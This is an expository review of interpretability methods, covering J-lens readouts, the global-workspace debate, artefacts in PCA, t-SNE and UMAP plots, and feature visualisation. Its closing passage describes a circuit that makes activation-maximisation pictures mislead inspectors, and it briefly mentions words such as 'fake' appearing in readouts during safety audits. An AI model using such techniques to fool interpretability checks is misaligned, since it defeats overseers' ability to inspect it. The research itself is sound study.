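Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate word that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The J-lens ranked this word highest on all six, narrowly ahead of the logit lens on two and well ahead on the other four. Such prompts are bound to disadvantage a lens trained to predict the output, and the tuned lens was best at predicting the next token, while the J-lens was worst. Their interventions are more informative. On prompts that need two steps of recall, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word changed the output about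 twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions for it.

### What the display shows

The J-lens display of Gurnee and colleagues extends the usual grid by letting users pin a token and see its rank at every layer and position as a heat map. This helps when a relevant word never reaches the top of the list. But pinning makes it easy for users to find whatever they are looking for among many thousands of tokens, so an unpinned list is better evidence.

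In their introductory example, Sonnet 4.5 responds to the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply" with only the count. The readout includes "halfway" and "done", which correspond to progress through the task and occur in neither the prompt nor the output. Words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" also rank near the top until the last few layers, where the next number replaces them. These words are less surprising than "halfway" because the prompt mentions introspection.

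Arithmetic is a cleaner case because the intermediate values are known in advance. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top rank in turn in Claude Opus 4.5, with 42 appearing about eight layers after 21. Intervention experiments showed that the calculation depends on the same depths. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently evaluating 3² − 2. Over the word "crookedly", the readout changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", and then to the rest of the word.

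In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens readout is mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the early layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or that the lens may fail to read what is there because it approximates so many later layers with one matrix. They could not tell from their data which explanation is right.

### The global workspace claim

The most contested part of the paper is its account of what these readable directions do. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have developed a functional counterpart to the workspace in global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness that began with the psychologist Bernard Baars. The theory holds that most of the brain's work happens unconsciously, in specialised systems running in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of these systems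 can read. If Gurnee and colleagues are right, the models' workspace is emergent in the first of the two senses, because nobody trained the models to have one.

Gurnee and colleagues' candidate is the J-space. Each token has a direction at each layer, its row of W_U J_ℓ. A vector lies in the J-space if it is a sum of a few token directions, typically no more than 25, with no negative weights. The definition needs these limits because there are more tokens than dimensions, so the directions together can reach practically any point in the residual stream. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such sum. They estimate that this part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the residual stream beyond what random directions would explain.

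To test what this small part does, they swap concepts by measuring how much of an activation lies along each of two token directions and exchanging the two amounts, leaving the rest unchanged. If the directions are perpendicular and of length 1, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" becomes one with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" and "ant" changed the top answer from 8 to 6.

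Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate word for a random one from the same category produced the expected new answer in 70% of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect at layers about 17 percentage points earlier than swapping the answer. This is evidence that the first swap doesn't change the answer directly, as it would if the "spider" direction contained some "8".

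Gurnee and colleagues also ran a harder test of whether the J-space part of a concept matters more than the rest. They obtained vectors for concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over suitable prompts. They then split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each separately. The first task in the table is to think of an item in a category and name it, and a swap succeeds if the new item reaches the top five outputs. The second task is to answer a two-step question, and a swap succeeds only if the new answer comes first.

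| Task | Variance in J-space part | Success with raw J-lens directions | With J-space part | With remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | 6–7% | 88% | 59% | 5% |
| Two-step question | 10–15% | 60% | 61% | 28% |

Holding the J-space part at its original values throughout the run reduced the 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect came from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

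The theory also requires that many processes can read the same content. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to match. Across 16 such functions of countries, months, animals and number words, these swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked most often for countries and least often for number words. A success rate of 40 to 53% supports shared use of these directions for some concepts, but falls well short of showing a universal format.

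The results that best rule out a trivial explanation are those in which a swap has no effect. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage. When asked, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts at similar rates in all these tasks, so its presence did not mean that the task depended on it. The contrast was even sharper for line lengths. When the model only had to break lines at the right width, no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed nothing. When it was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

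In a broader ablation, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers, sparing any token that the intact model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5 kept its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text. Its score on two-step recall dropped to near zero under the heaviest ablation, and its translation, summarising and sonnet writing fell well below the level of the intact Haiku 4.5. On the same mathematics problems, the ablation affected the model much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. Using the same problems partly addresses the objection that any damage hurts performance more on harder tasks. The result fits the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results, though written working also makes each step easier.

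### Commentaries and objections

Anthropic invited outside commentaries, collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The first is by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the neuronal version of the theory. They called the result a landmark in consciousness research, but noted that the J-space, unlike the brain's workspace, has no dedicated units and that a transformer lacks the recurrent loops that sustain the workspace in the brain. They also noted that the draft they first read did not show ignition, the sudden all-or-none entry of content into the workspace that the theory predicts.

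Gurnee and colleagues responded with a new experiment in which they replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In early layers, the activation followed the mixture roughly in proportion. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This measurement does not depend on the J-lens, so it is a useful check on where the proposed workspace begins. Dehaene and Naccache accepted the switch as an all-or-none transition but said it was still unclear whether the workspace's capacity limits resemble human ones. In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues considered the paper the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models yet to come from work on model internals. They remained very uncertain whether the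 models have experiences and had doubts about parts of the workspace argument. Anthropic states that none of this shows whether Claude feels anything.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is far more critical. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026), he argues that the finding follows from the method. The J-lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's output, so it is unsurprising that they are reportable, and Hoel thinks that reasoning and generalisation come with reportability. Gurnee and colleagues concede the first point, as they expected the link to verbal report from the way the lens is constructed. The second point is less convincing, because in the Spanish experiment a reportable concept was present in every task but had an effect in only some of them, so a concept can be reportable without being in use.

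Hoel's criticism of how the layers are divided is stronger. Gurnee and colleagues divide Sonnet 4.5 into an early block, a middle workspace and a late block that prepares the output, partly because a similarity map of the J-lens directions at different layers shows three squares. They admit that they placed the boundary of the late block somewhat after the fact, that other models show more gradual transitions, and that plotting only some of the layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are. Hoel cites an independent analysis of open models that did not find the three squares. The number of blocks also seems to depend on the lens. *R-lens: making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) reports four or five bands for the J-lens in the open model Qwen3.6-27B, but two or three for a modified version of the lens. Similarity maps are therefore weak evidence either for or against a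 workspace.

A reader of Hoel's essay who works in AI research raised a different objection. The reader argued that any network that has to chain steps efficiently should learn a small set of directions that hold intermediate values and that many components reuse. On this view, the structure is a predictable by-product of training, and comparing it with a global workspace yields no further predictions. The reader said that only ignition would distinguish a workspace, and that the paper could not show it. The experiment with mixed countries at least partly answers this, though Hoel thinks it merely shows a model settling on one reading of an ambiguous input.

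The two sides hardly disagree about the by-product itself. Gurnee and colleagues say that a common format is computationally useful, and Dehaene and Naccache suggest that brains and models may arrive at it for the same reason. Nanda also expected widely used concepts to have consistent directions, much as good code has clear interfaces between its parts. Even an expected structure has to be found and measured, which the swaps do. They provide less evidence on whether to call it a global workspace. It is also unknown whether the structure forms gradually or abruptly, and finding out would require a series of training checkpoints.

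Nanda's review is the most useful guide to how well the evidence holds up, because he and two junior researchers repeated several of the experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, with a lens computed from 25 prompts. He defends the smaller claim that the model has a working memory for intermediate variables and that the J-lens gives approximate access to it. He also considered whether apparent two-step recall might be a single step. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could add a general "Frenchness" to a "capital city" direction and arrive at Paris without identifying France. The timing of the swaps in Sonnet 4.5 is evidence against this. However, on some of the Qwen prompts he examined, swapping the intermediate word was about as effective as swapping the answer, so this evidence may not generalise to every model.

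*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an effect in which the J-space plays no part. The paper splits activations into a J-space part and a remainder and swaps each between runs. Swapping the remainder alone reproduced the full effect and brought the rate at which the model accepted a claim to zero. Swapping only the J-space part left the rate at 0.45 to 0.467, whether it had 5 directions or 200. Yet at the same position, the lens displayed words such as "but", "incorrectly" and "instead", which look relevant to accepting or rejecting a claim. When the same activations were split with a sparse autoencoder, both parts had a substantial effect. The case shows how easily a plausible readout could mislead, although Gurnee and colleagues never claimed that all computation passes through the J-space.

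### Missing concepts and spurious words

A J-lens can show only concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the user has to connect, and a number that the tokeniser splits into digits may not appear at all. Gurnee and colleagues think this explains some of their failed swaps. They propose a way to compute directions for longer phrases, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the same problem. Even with a complete vocabulary, the readout would still be an unordered collection, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" would not show which belongs with which.

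The vocabulary can also make a lens more informative. Single Chinese tokens often represent whole phrases, and on ambiguous lines of text Nanda and his colleagues found tokens in Qwen meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence". These tokens appeared less when added context made the meaning clear. Steering against them made the model worse at identifying the kind of text it was given, although the steering may just have disrupted the model generally. Nanda considers these findings preliminary.

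Gurnee and colleagues found the opposite problem at some positions, even in the middle layers, where they could not make sense of the top tokens. They did not measure how often this happens. Nanda expects false positives and recommends the lens for generating hypotheses more than for confirming them. The same caution applies in safety audits, where words such as "fake" have appeared in the readout while the model's output seemed innocent.

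The method can fail completely on a small model. *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026) describes a lens that seemed to do well on one measure but mostly listed commas, spaces and other filler. Across 60 test prompts, only nine different tokens ever ranked first. The lens appeared to succeed because two of GPT-2's coordinates have extremely large values, the same kind of activation that accompanies attention sinks, and because common tokens are often correct. Excluding the first 32 positions of each text from the average improved the typical rank of the correct token in early layers from 8,320 to 408, still roughly 100 times worse than the logit lens. Nanda likewise skipped the first four tokens because of their large activations. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from such exclusions in Sonnet 4.5, so a procedure that works for one model may need adjusting for another.

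### The R-lens and the J++ lens

Two repairs followed within months. The R-lens, online by August 2026, changes how derivatives pass backward through the model. Its developers suspected that errors accumulate on the way from the last layer to the early ones, so they borrowed rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing credit for an output among a network's parts.

One rule treats the scaling factor in each normalisation step as a constant. Another simplifies the derivative of the MLP's non-linear function. The third applies where the MLP multiplies two numbers. If these are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each number by the product's derivative with respect to it and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12, so the ordinary gradient counts the product twice. The R-lens halves each term, which brings the total back to 6. These rules do not change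 the model's own computation, and the result is again one matrix per layer.

The R-lens post compares the two lenses on open models, using actual layer numbers. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens first showed it at layer 14. On "Jordan" in the basketball prompt, "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the J-lens. The R-lens also produced far fewer meaningless tokens in early layers. It had no advantage on the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size, up to the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

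An early "Japan" could reflect only the association between two words. To test whether the models use these directions, the developers removed them on 30 two-step questions and measured the loss of accuracy. In nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. The same was true when they removed directions only in the first half of the layers, except in two smaller mixture-of-experts models. At least in these open models, then, part of the noise in early layers came from the lens. The collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* contains matched J-lens and R-lens pairs for eight models, so others can repeat the comparison.

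The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced in *Circuits Updates* in October, changes how the J-lens averages over positions. The original J-lens gives every position equal weight, although some contribute very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens groups the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. It also adopts the rules of the R-lens and filters out spurious tokens afterwards. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it reveals intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, but they ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

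Filtering out meaningless tokens removes a nuisance, but it can also hide a sign that the lens has failed at a particular position. After filtering, that position can show a list of real words, and the user can only find out whether the model uses any of them by running an intervention.

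## Scatter plots of high-dimensional states

A scatter plot shows many activations at once, each as a point in two or three dimensions, and researchers look for clusters, lines or loops among the points. A lens, by contrast, translates one activation at a time and can show only what the vocabulary has a word for. Researchers also use scatter plots to compare attention heads and to follow a model through training.

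These plots inevitably distort some of the distances between points. In a space with 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 small's residual stream, 769 points can all be the same distance from one another, but in a plane only three can. Any flat drawing of the 769 points has to place some pairs closer together than others, and a viewer could easily mistake the close ones for groups. Real activations are rarely spread so evenly, but every projection still distorts some distances to preserve others.

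### What PCA, t-SNE and UMAP preserve

Principal component analysis (PCA) picks out the directions in which the points differ most. It subtracts the average of all the points, finds the direction along which they have the largest variance, then the direction at right angles to it with the largest remaining variance, and so on. The plot shows each point's coordinates along two or three of these directions, the principal components. Draganov and Dohn (2024), in *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction*, write the objective as minimising

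‖G_X − G_Y‖²

Here G_X holds the dot products between all pairs of original points, after subtracting the average, and G_Y holds those between the drawn points.

This problem has an exact solution, so PCA gives the same picture every time, apart from mirror images. Each component holds a known share of the total variance, so we can also calculate how much the picture leaves out. With the 769 equidistant points, every component holds 1/768 of the variance, so even the best two-dimensional picture holds only 0.26%. A PCA plot can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it, so points far apart in the plot are also far apart in the model, but points that coincide in the plot may not be close in the model.

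t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) largely gives up on long distances and tries to keep each point's neighbours. It first turns distances into probabilities. The probability that point i would choose point j as its neighbour falls with distance along a bell curve:

p(j|i) ∝ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The width σᵢ differs from point to point, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, the perplexity. t-SNE then averages the two directions into one value pᵢⱼ for each pair. For the drawn points it uses a curve with a longer tail:

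qᵢⱼ ∝ 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

Starting from some initial arrangement, it moves the drawn points in small steps to reduce the mismatch:

Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Each term is weighted by pᵢⱼ, so separating two true neighbours raises the loss sharply, while getting the distance between two remote points wrong has almost no effect on it.

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) builds a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and gives each link a weight between 0 and 1. It then pulls linked points together in the drawing and pushes randomly sampled pairs apart. In theory this minimises a mismatch between link weights and drawn distances, much as t-SNE does, but Draganov and Dohn point out that the shortcuts that make UMAP fast change what it minimises. Researchers took several years to work out what it minimises in practice.

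| Method | Mainly preserves | Settings that change the picture | Same picture each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Large-scale spread | Choice and scaling of points, components shown | Yes, apart from mirror images |
| t-SNE | Close neighbours | Perplexity, starting positions, number of steps | Only with a fixed start |
| UMAP | Close neighbours | Number of neighbours, minimum spacing, distance measure, starting positions | Only with a fixed random seed |

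### False clusters, tears and unstable layouts

A low perplexity in t-SNE or a small number of neighbours in UMAP can produce clusters that the data do not contain. Even in a featureless cloud, every point has a few neighbours that are slightly nearer than the rest by chance. If points are attracted only to those neighbours, they contract into clumps with gaps between them. The width of the gaps means little, since neither method is designed to preserve long distances.

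The opposite error is to split a continuous region. A flat map of a globe has to cut the surface somewhere, and so does a flat plot of activations that lie on a closed surface. t-SNE and UMAP penalise such a cut only lightly, because it separates only the neighbouring points on either side of it. The plot can then appear to show two distinct groups where the activations are continuous.

Layouts also vary between runs, because the starting positions and UMAP's sampled repulsions can differ. Small changes in the data can change the layout too. Draganov and Dohn added 10 or 20 points to a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. The new points lay exactly on the sheet, and the PCA picture stayed the same, but the UMAP picture changed considerably. In another test, UMAP produced similar pictures for three different datasets: a flat sheet, a sheet with a line of points sticking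 out at right angles, and a sheet with strong noise in the third dimension.

These problems matter because researchers often judge a network by such plots. Draganov and Dohn list 45 papers that use t-SNE or UMAP to check whether a network has learned the right features, on the assumption that a good network visibly separates the classes. To test this assumption informally on their colleagues, they trained an image classifier on handwritten digits with a low learning rate and plotted its last convolutional layer at four points in training. The classifier's accuracy was about 70% at one point and above 90% at the other three. Their colleagues picked out the plot with the lowest accuracy about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for guessing. The plots therefore contained some information, but far too little for the way those papers use them. Draganov and Dohn do not say how many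 colleagues took part, and they tested only one network on one easy dataset.

### Quality scores for projections

Several scores measure how faithful a projection is. The most common for neighbour-based methods is trustworthiness, which penalises false neighbours, points that are among the k nearest in the plot but not in the original space:

T = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k)

Here n is the number of points, the inner sum runs over the false neighbours j of point i, and r(i, j) is the rank of j among i's neighbours in the original space. With k = 50, a false neighbour that ranks 60th adds 10 to the sum, and one that ranks 1,000th adds 950. A perfect plot scores 1. A random arrangement scores about 0.5 if k is small compared with n, so a score of 0.8 is only about 0.3 above chance.

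Trustworthiness stays close to 1 even when a plot tears one continuous cloud into ten clusters, because nearly every point's neighbours in the plot are still its neighbours in the original space. A companion score, continuity, penalises plots that separate true neighbours. Neither score measures the size of the gaps between clusters.

Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, object that such scores are hard to interpret for a single plot and do not explain why an expected cluster is missing. They propose two scores computed only from the labels and the neighbour graph that t-SNE or UMAP builds before drawing the plot. Precision is the share of a point's link weight that goes to points with the same label. Recall is the share of all other points with the same label that the point links to. Suppose a point has links of weight 0.9 and 0.6 to points with its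 own label and a link of weight 0.5 to a point with another label. Its precision is 1.5 / 2.0, or 0.75. If 20 other points share its label, its recall is 2 / 20, or 0.1.

The two scores need to be read together, since precision tends to be highest when each point has very few links, which is also when false clusters are likely. They are mainly useful for locating a fault. If the graph does not separate the labels, no drawing based on it can be expected to. If the graph separates them but the plot does not, the fault is in the drawing step. But high scores show only that activations with the same label are neighbours. The model may not use the property behind the label, and the scores do not measure unlabelled structure.

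### Smooth curves from random walks

PCA has no perplexity setting and no random start, but it can turn accumulated noise into smooth curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus a random step. In a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two steps are almost at right angles. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two positions is then proportional to the number of steps between them. For example, a hundred steps of length 1 cover a distance of about 10, wherever in the walk they begin.

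All the distances therefore depend only on time, and so does the PCA picture. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein prove that in a long walk of n steps, the coordinate on component k at step t is proportional to

(1/k) cos(πkt / n)

The first component follows half a cosine wave and the second a whole one. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Component k holds a share of the variance equal to 6/(π²k²):

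| Component | Share of variance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 15.2% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 82.7% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 86.5% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 89.0% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 90.7% |

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein put the total for the first two components at roughly 80%, but their formula gives 76%. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves.

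The result undermines a common way of plotting training, in which researchers recorded a network's parameters throughout training, drew the path with PCA, and noted that two components held most of the variance. A random walk would give the same pattern, so neither the high share of variance nor the smooth arc shows that training follows a simple route. The bend in the arc does not show a change of course either, because in a random walk it always falls halfway through the recording. An easy check is to plot only the first half of the steps, which would produce a new parabola with its bend at the quarter mark of the full recording.

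Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also recorded the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters. In the middle of training, the path of the parameters looked almost identical to a random walk, except that the first component held more of the variance. This excess was largest at the end of training. A random walk with constant drift also has extra variance in its first component, so the excess is evidence that the parameters kept moving in one direction, though the curves in the later components are not.

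Similar artefacts occur outside training paths. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a neuroscience example in which every neuron carries the same bump-shaped signal z(t), but with a slightly different delay τ. For small delays, each response is approximately z(t) + τz′(t), up to a factor. PCA then finds a second component shaped like the derivative z′, although there is only one signal. Dyer and Kording (2023) warn in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on related work, that dimensionality reduction optimises particular statistical properties of the data, which need not match the most intuitive explanation.

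### Circles for days and months

Some shapes have passed tests that do not depend on the plot. The best known are the circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). Nobody trained these models to arrange the days of the week in a circle, so the circles are emergent in the first sense.

Engels and colleagues grouped the features of a sparse autoencoder by the similarity of their directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results with PCA. In GPT-2, one group showed the days of the week in calendar order around a circle, another showed the months, and a third showed the years of the twentieth century. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components because the first measured how strongly the group was active, so a plot of the first two could have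 missed it.

Among 1,000 groups, a few were bound to look interesting by chance. Engels and colleagues therefore scored each group on whether its shape was truly two-dimensional. A flat cloud can arise from two unrelated one-dimensional features, or from two features that are never active together. To rule out the first case, they rotated the axes and measured the dependence between the two coordinates at the angle where it was weakest. For the second, they looked for a thin band that contained a large share of the points. The days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of the 1,000 groups on the combined score. The score is purely statistical and does not show that a model uses the circle.

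For that they used calendar arithmetic, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 day questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, which is no better than guessing, even though it has the circles. A model can clearly have a shape without having the ability one would associate with it.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a plane in which the activations for the starting day lay on a circle. They then moved an activation to a different day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation at the starting day's token. When they tried other points in the plane, including some far from the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle. This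 is good evidence that both models read the starting day from the circle, but it does not show that they calculate by moving around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht et al., 2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for such questions.

Engels and colleagues found signs that the circle is continuous. "Very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday, as if the positions in between stood for times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, but concluded that the model represents the time of day elsewhere. For clock times the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of a similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's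 predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

They also moved activations steadily around the circle at layer 2 and measured the effect on the output. The output changed in steps, varying little near each day and quickly in between. The same movement at layer 28 changed the output smoothly, which explains why an earlier study that intervened there treated the circle as continuous. Close to the output, changing an activation changes the scores almost directly, even if the model would never produce that activation itself.

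Natural text showed the same pattern after a correction for context. In nearly 33,000 web excerpts ending in a day of the week, each day's points were widely scattered and seemed to fill the ring. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which removes whatever the context adds to all days alike. The scatter shrank from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven separate clusters. The days therefore lie in a circle, but the line a viewer sees joining them is mostly imagined. Days are discrete, as Gupta and colleagues note, so the result may not hold for something like colour.

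### A curve for counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), first published online nine months before the J-lens paper, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit.

They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. PCA of these 150 averages showed a twisting curve, similar to a helix in the first three components, and the first six components held 95% of the variance. That share is not strong evidence of a special low-dimensional structure, because by the formula above a random walk would also have about 91% of its variance in its first six components. A sequence tends to produce a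 smooth curve with most of its variance in a few components whenever neighbouring members are similar and distant ones are not.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the twists in much the same way. They built an artificial set of vectors arranged in a circle, each similar to its neighbours and at right angles to the rest, and reduced it to five dimensions. The curve developed ripples, and vectors some distance apart became alternately less and more similar. They regard this as an efficient solution, because a straight line would have to be extremely long to keep 150 counts distinguishable and a separate dimension for each count would waste space. This argument is plausible, but it implies that the ripples reflect how tightly the model packs the counts rather than how it uses them.

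Their interventions provide the real support. Compared with removing random subspaces of the same size, removing the six-dimensional subspace substantially harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a second test, they took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they made the replacement only within the six dimensions. Because the replacement values came from real text, this test avoids the problem of positions that the model never uses.

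In a later step, one attention head's QK matrix rotates the curve for the current count so that it lines up, with a slight offset, with a similar curve for the line width. This makes the head attend to the previous line break when the line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such alignment.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) repeated the analysis on another model. It found two components that rotate as the count increases and a third that rises almost steadily, forming a helix. It used ablation at layer 5 to test whether the helix matters for line breaks, then used the helix as a target for further training to improve the model's line breaking.

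### Strands in the addition plot

PCA showed the days and the character counts clearly. In *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the main structure is visible only with t-SNE and UMAP, so artefacts are a greater concern. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and recorded the last layer's state just before the model wrote the fifth digit of the answer.

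In the UMAP plot, the activations form ten clusters, one for each digit the model is about to write, as expected so close to the output. Each cluster divides into three strands according to the carry from the column to the right, which can be 0, 1 or 2. Wen and colleagues connect strands that share the same column sum. For example, if the digits in a column add up to 3, the model should write 3, 4 or 5 depending on the carry, and a continuous path runs through those three clusters. Most wrong answers lie on these paths between clusters, where the carry appears ambiguous.

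PCA showed the ten clusters but not the strands. Its first two components held 9.76% and 8.22% of the variance. Trustworthiness scores (k = 50) were 0.863 for PCA, 0.991 for t-SNE and 0.995 for UMAP. Wen and colleagues conclude that the structure is non-linear and regard the agreement between t-SNE and UMAP as strong evidence that it is real.

Neither conclusion follows from the plots. Their logistic regression probe, which can only draw straight boundaries, identified the carry from the full activation with 96.8% accuracy, so a linear projection that separates the carries must exist. PCA did not select it because PCA ranks directions by variance, and the carry accounts for little of the variance. The agreement between t-SNE and UMAP makes an accident of one run or one program less likely, but it is not independent evidence. Both methods start from nearest neighbours and work by attraction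 and repulsion, and Draganov and Dohn cite earlier work showing that the two are effectively identical up to one setting. An artefact of the shared approach would therefore appear in both. The high trustworthiness scores are not independent evidence either, since they measure how well neighbourhoods are preserved, which is what both methods are designed to do.

Two analyses that use no projection provide better support. Wen and colleagues measured distances in the original 2,560 dimensions and found the same ordering along most of the paths, except where a path would have to cross from 9 to 0. They also calculated a continuous version of the carry from the digits further to the right. Values of 1.51 and 1.98, for example, both mean a carry of 1, but 1.98 is only just short of 2. The model's error rate rose sharply near whole numbers and was lowest halfway between them, as expected if the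 model estimates this quantity with some noise and then rounds down. A curve based on that assumption fitted the error rates fairly well (R² = 0.80).

In the steering experiment, Wen and colleagues pushed activations from the cluster for 4 towards the cluster for 5. The model's answer changed after a smaller push for activations near the boundary than for those deep inside a cluster. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the experiment used the last layer, where a push towards the 5 cluster should raise the score for "5" however the model arrived at its answer. Gupta and colleagues' comparison of layers 2 and 28 suggests a more demanding test, which would shift the carry in an earlier layer and let the model complete the addition.

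## Pictures of single neurons and learned features

Scatter plots show how the activations at one layer relate to one another. To find out what a single neuron responds to, researchers look for inputs that activate it strongly. They either compute an artificial input that maximises its activation or search a dataset for the real inputs that activate it most.

### Activation maximisation

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the first approach, activation maximisation, in 2009. For an image network it searches for the image

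x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation on image x, R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The program starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the expression in brackets, changes all the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeats this many times.

Without regularisation, optimising an image to activate a neuron usually produces a fine, noisy pattern that activates the neuron strongly but looks like nothing in a photograph. Two remedies are to penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels and to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly between steps, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Such regularisation makes the picture readable, but part of what a viewer sees then comes from the designer's assumptions about natural images.

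Natural images seem to be more informative than synthetic ones. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) showed people images that strongly or weakly activated part of a vision network, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. People chose correctly 92% of the time after seeing natural images and 82% after seeing synthetic ones, compared with 50% by chance.

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues introduced activation atlases in 2019, extending the method from single neurons to whole layers. They recorded the activations of the image classifier InceptionV1 on a million images, arranged them in a plane with UMAP, averaged the activations in each cell of a grid, and synthesised an image for each average. The atlas suggested that the network partly recognised great white sharks by a pattern resembling the stitching on a baseball. They tested this by pasting a baseball onto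 a photograph of a grey whale, which changed the network's answer to great white shark. However, UMAP can place unrelated activations in the same cell, and their average may not match any activation the network produces.

Activation maximisation is harder for text because tokens can't be changed in small steps. Language-model tools therefore mostly list real passages that activate a neuron. More recently, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave an AI agent descriptions of neurons and had it write passages to match. Some of these passages activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

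### Visualisations that mislead on purpose

The input that activates a neuron most strongly may not resemble the inputs the neuron normally receives. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues exploited this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). They added a small circuit to an image network to distinguish natural images from the synthetic ones produced during activation maximisation. The circuit passes on the neuron's usual response to natural images, but for synthetic images it substitutes a response to a pattern the researchers chose. The visualisation then shows that pattern, while the network classifies natural images as before.

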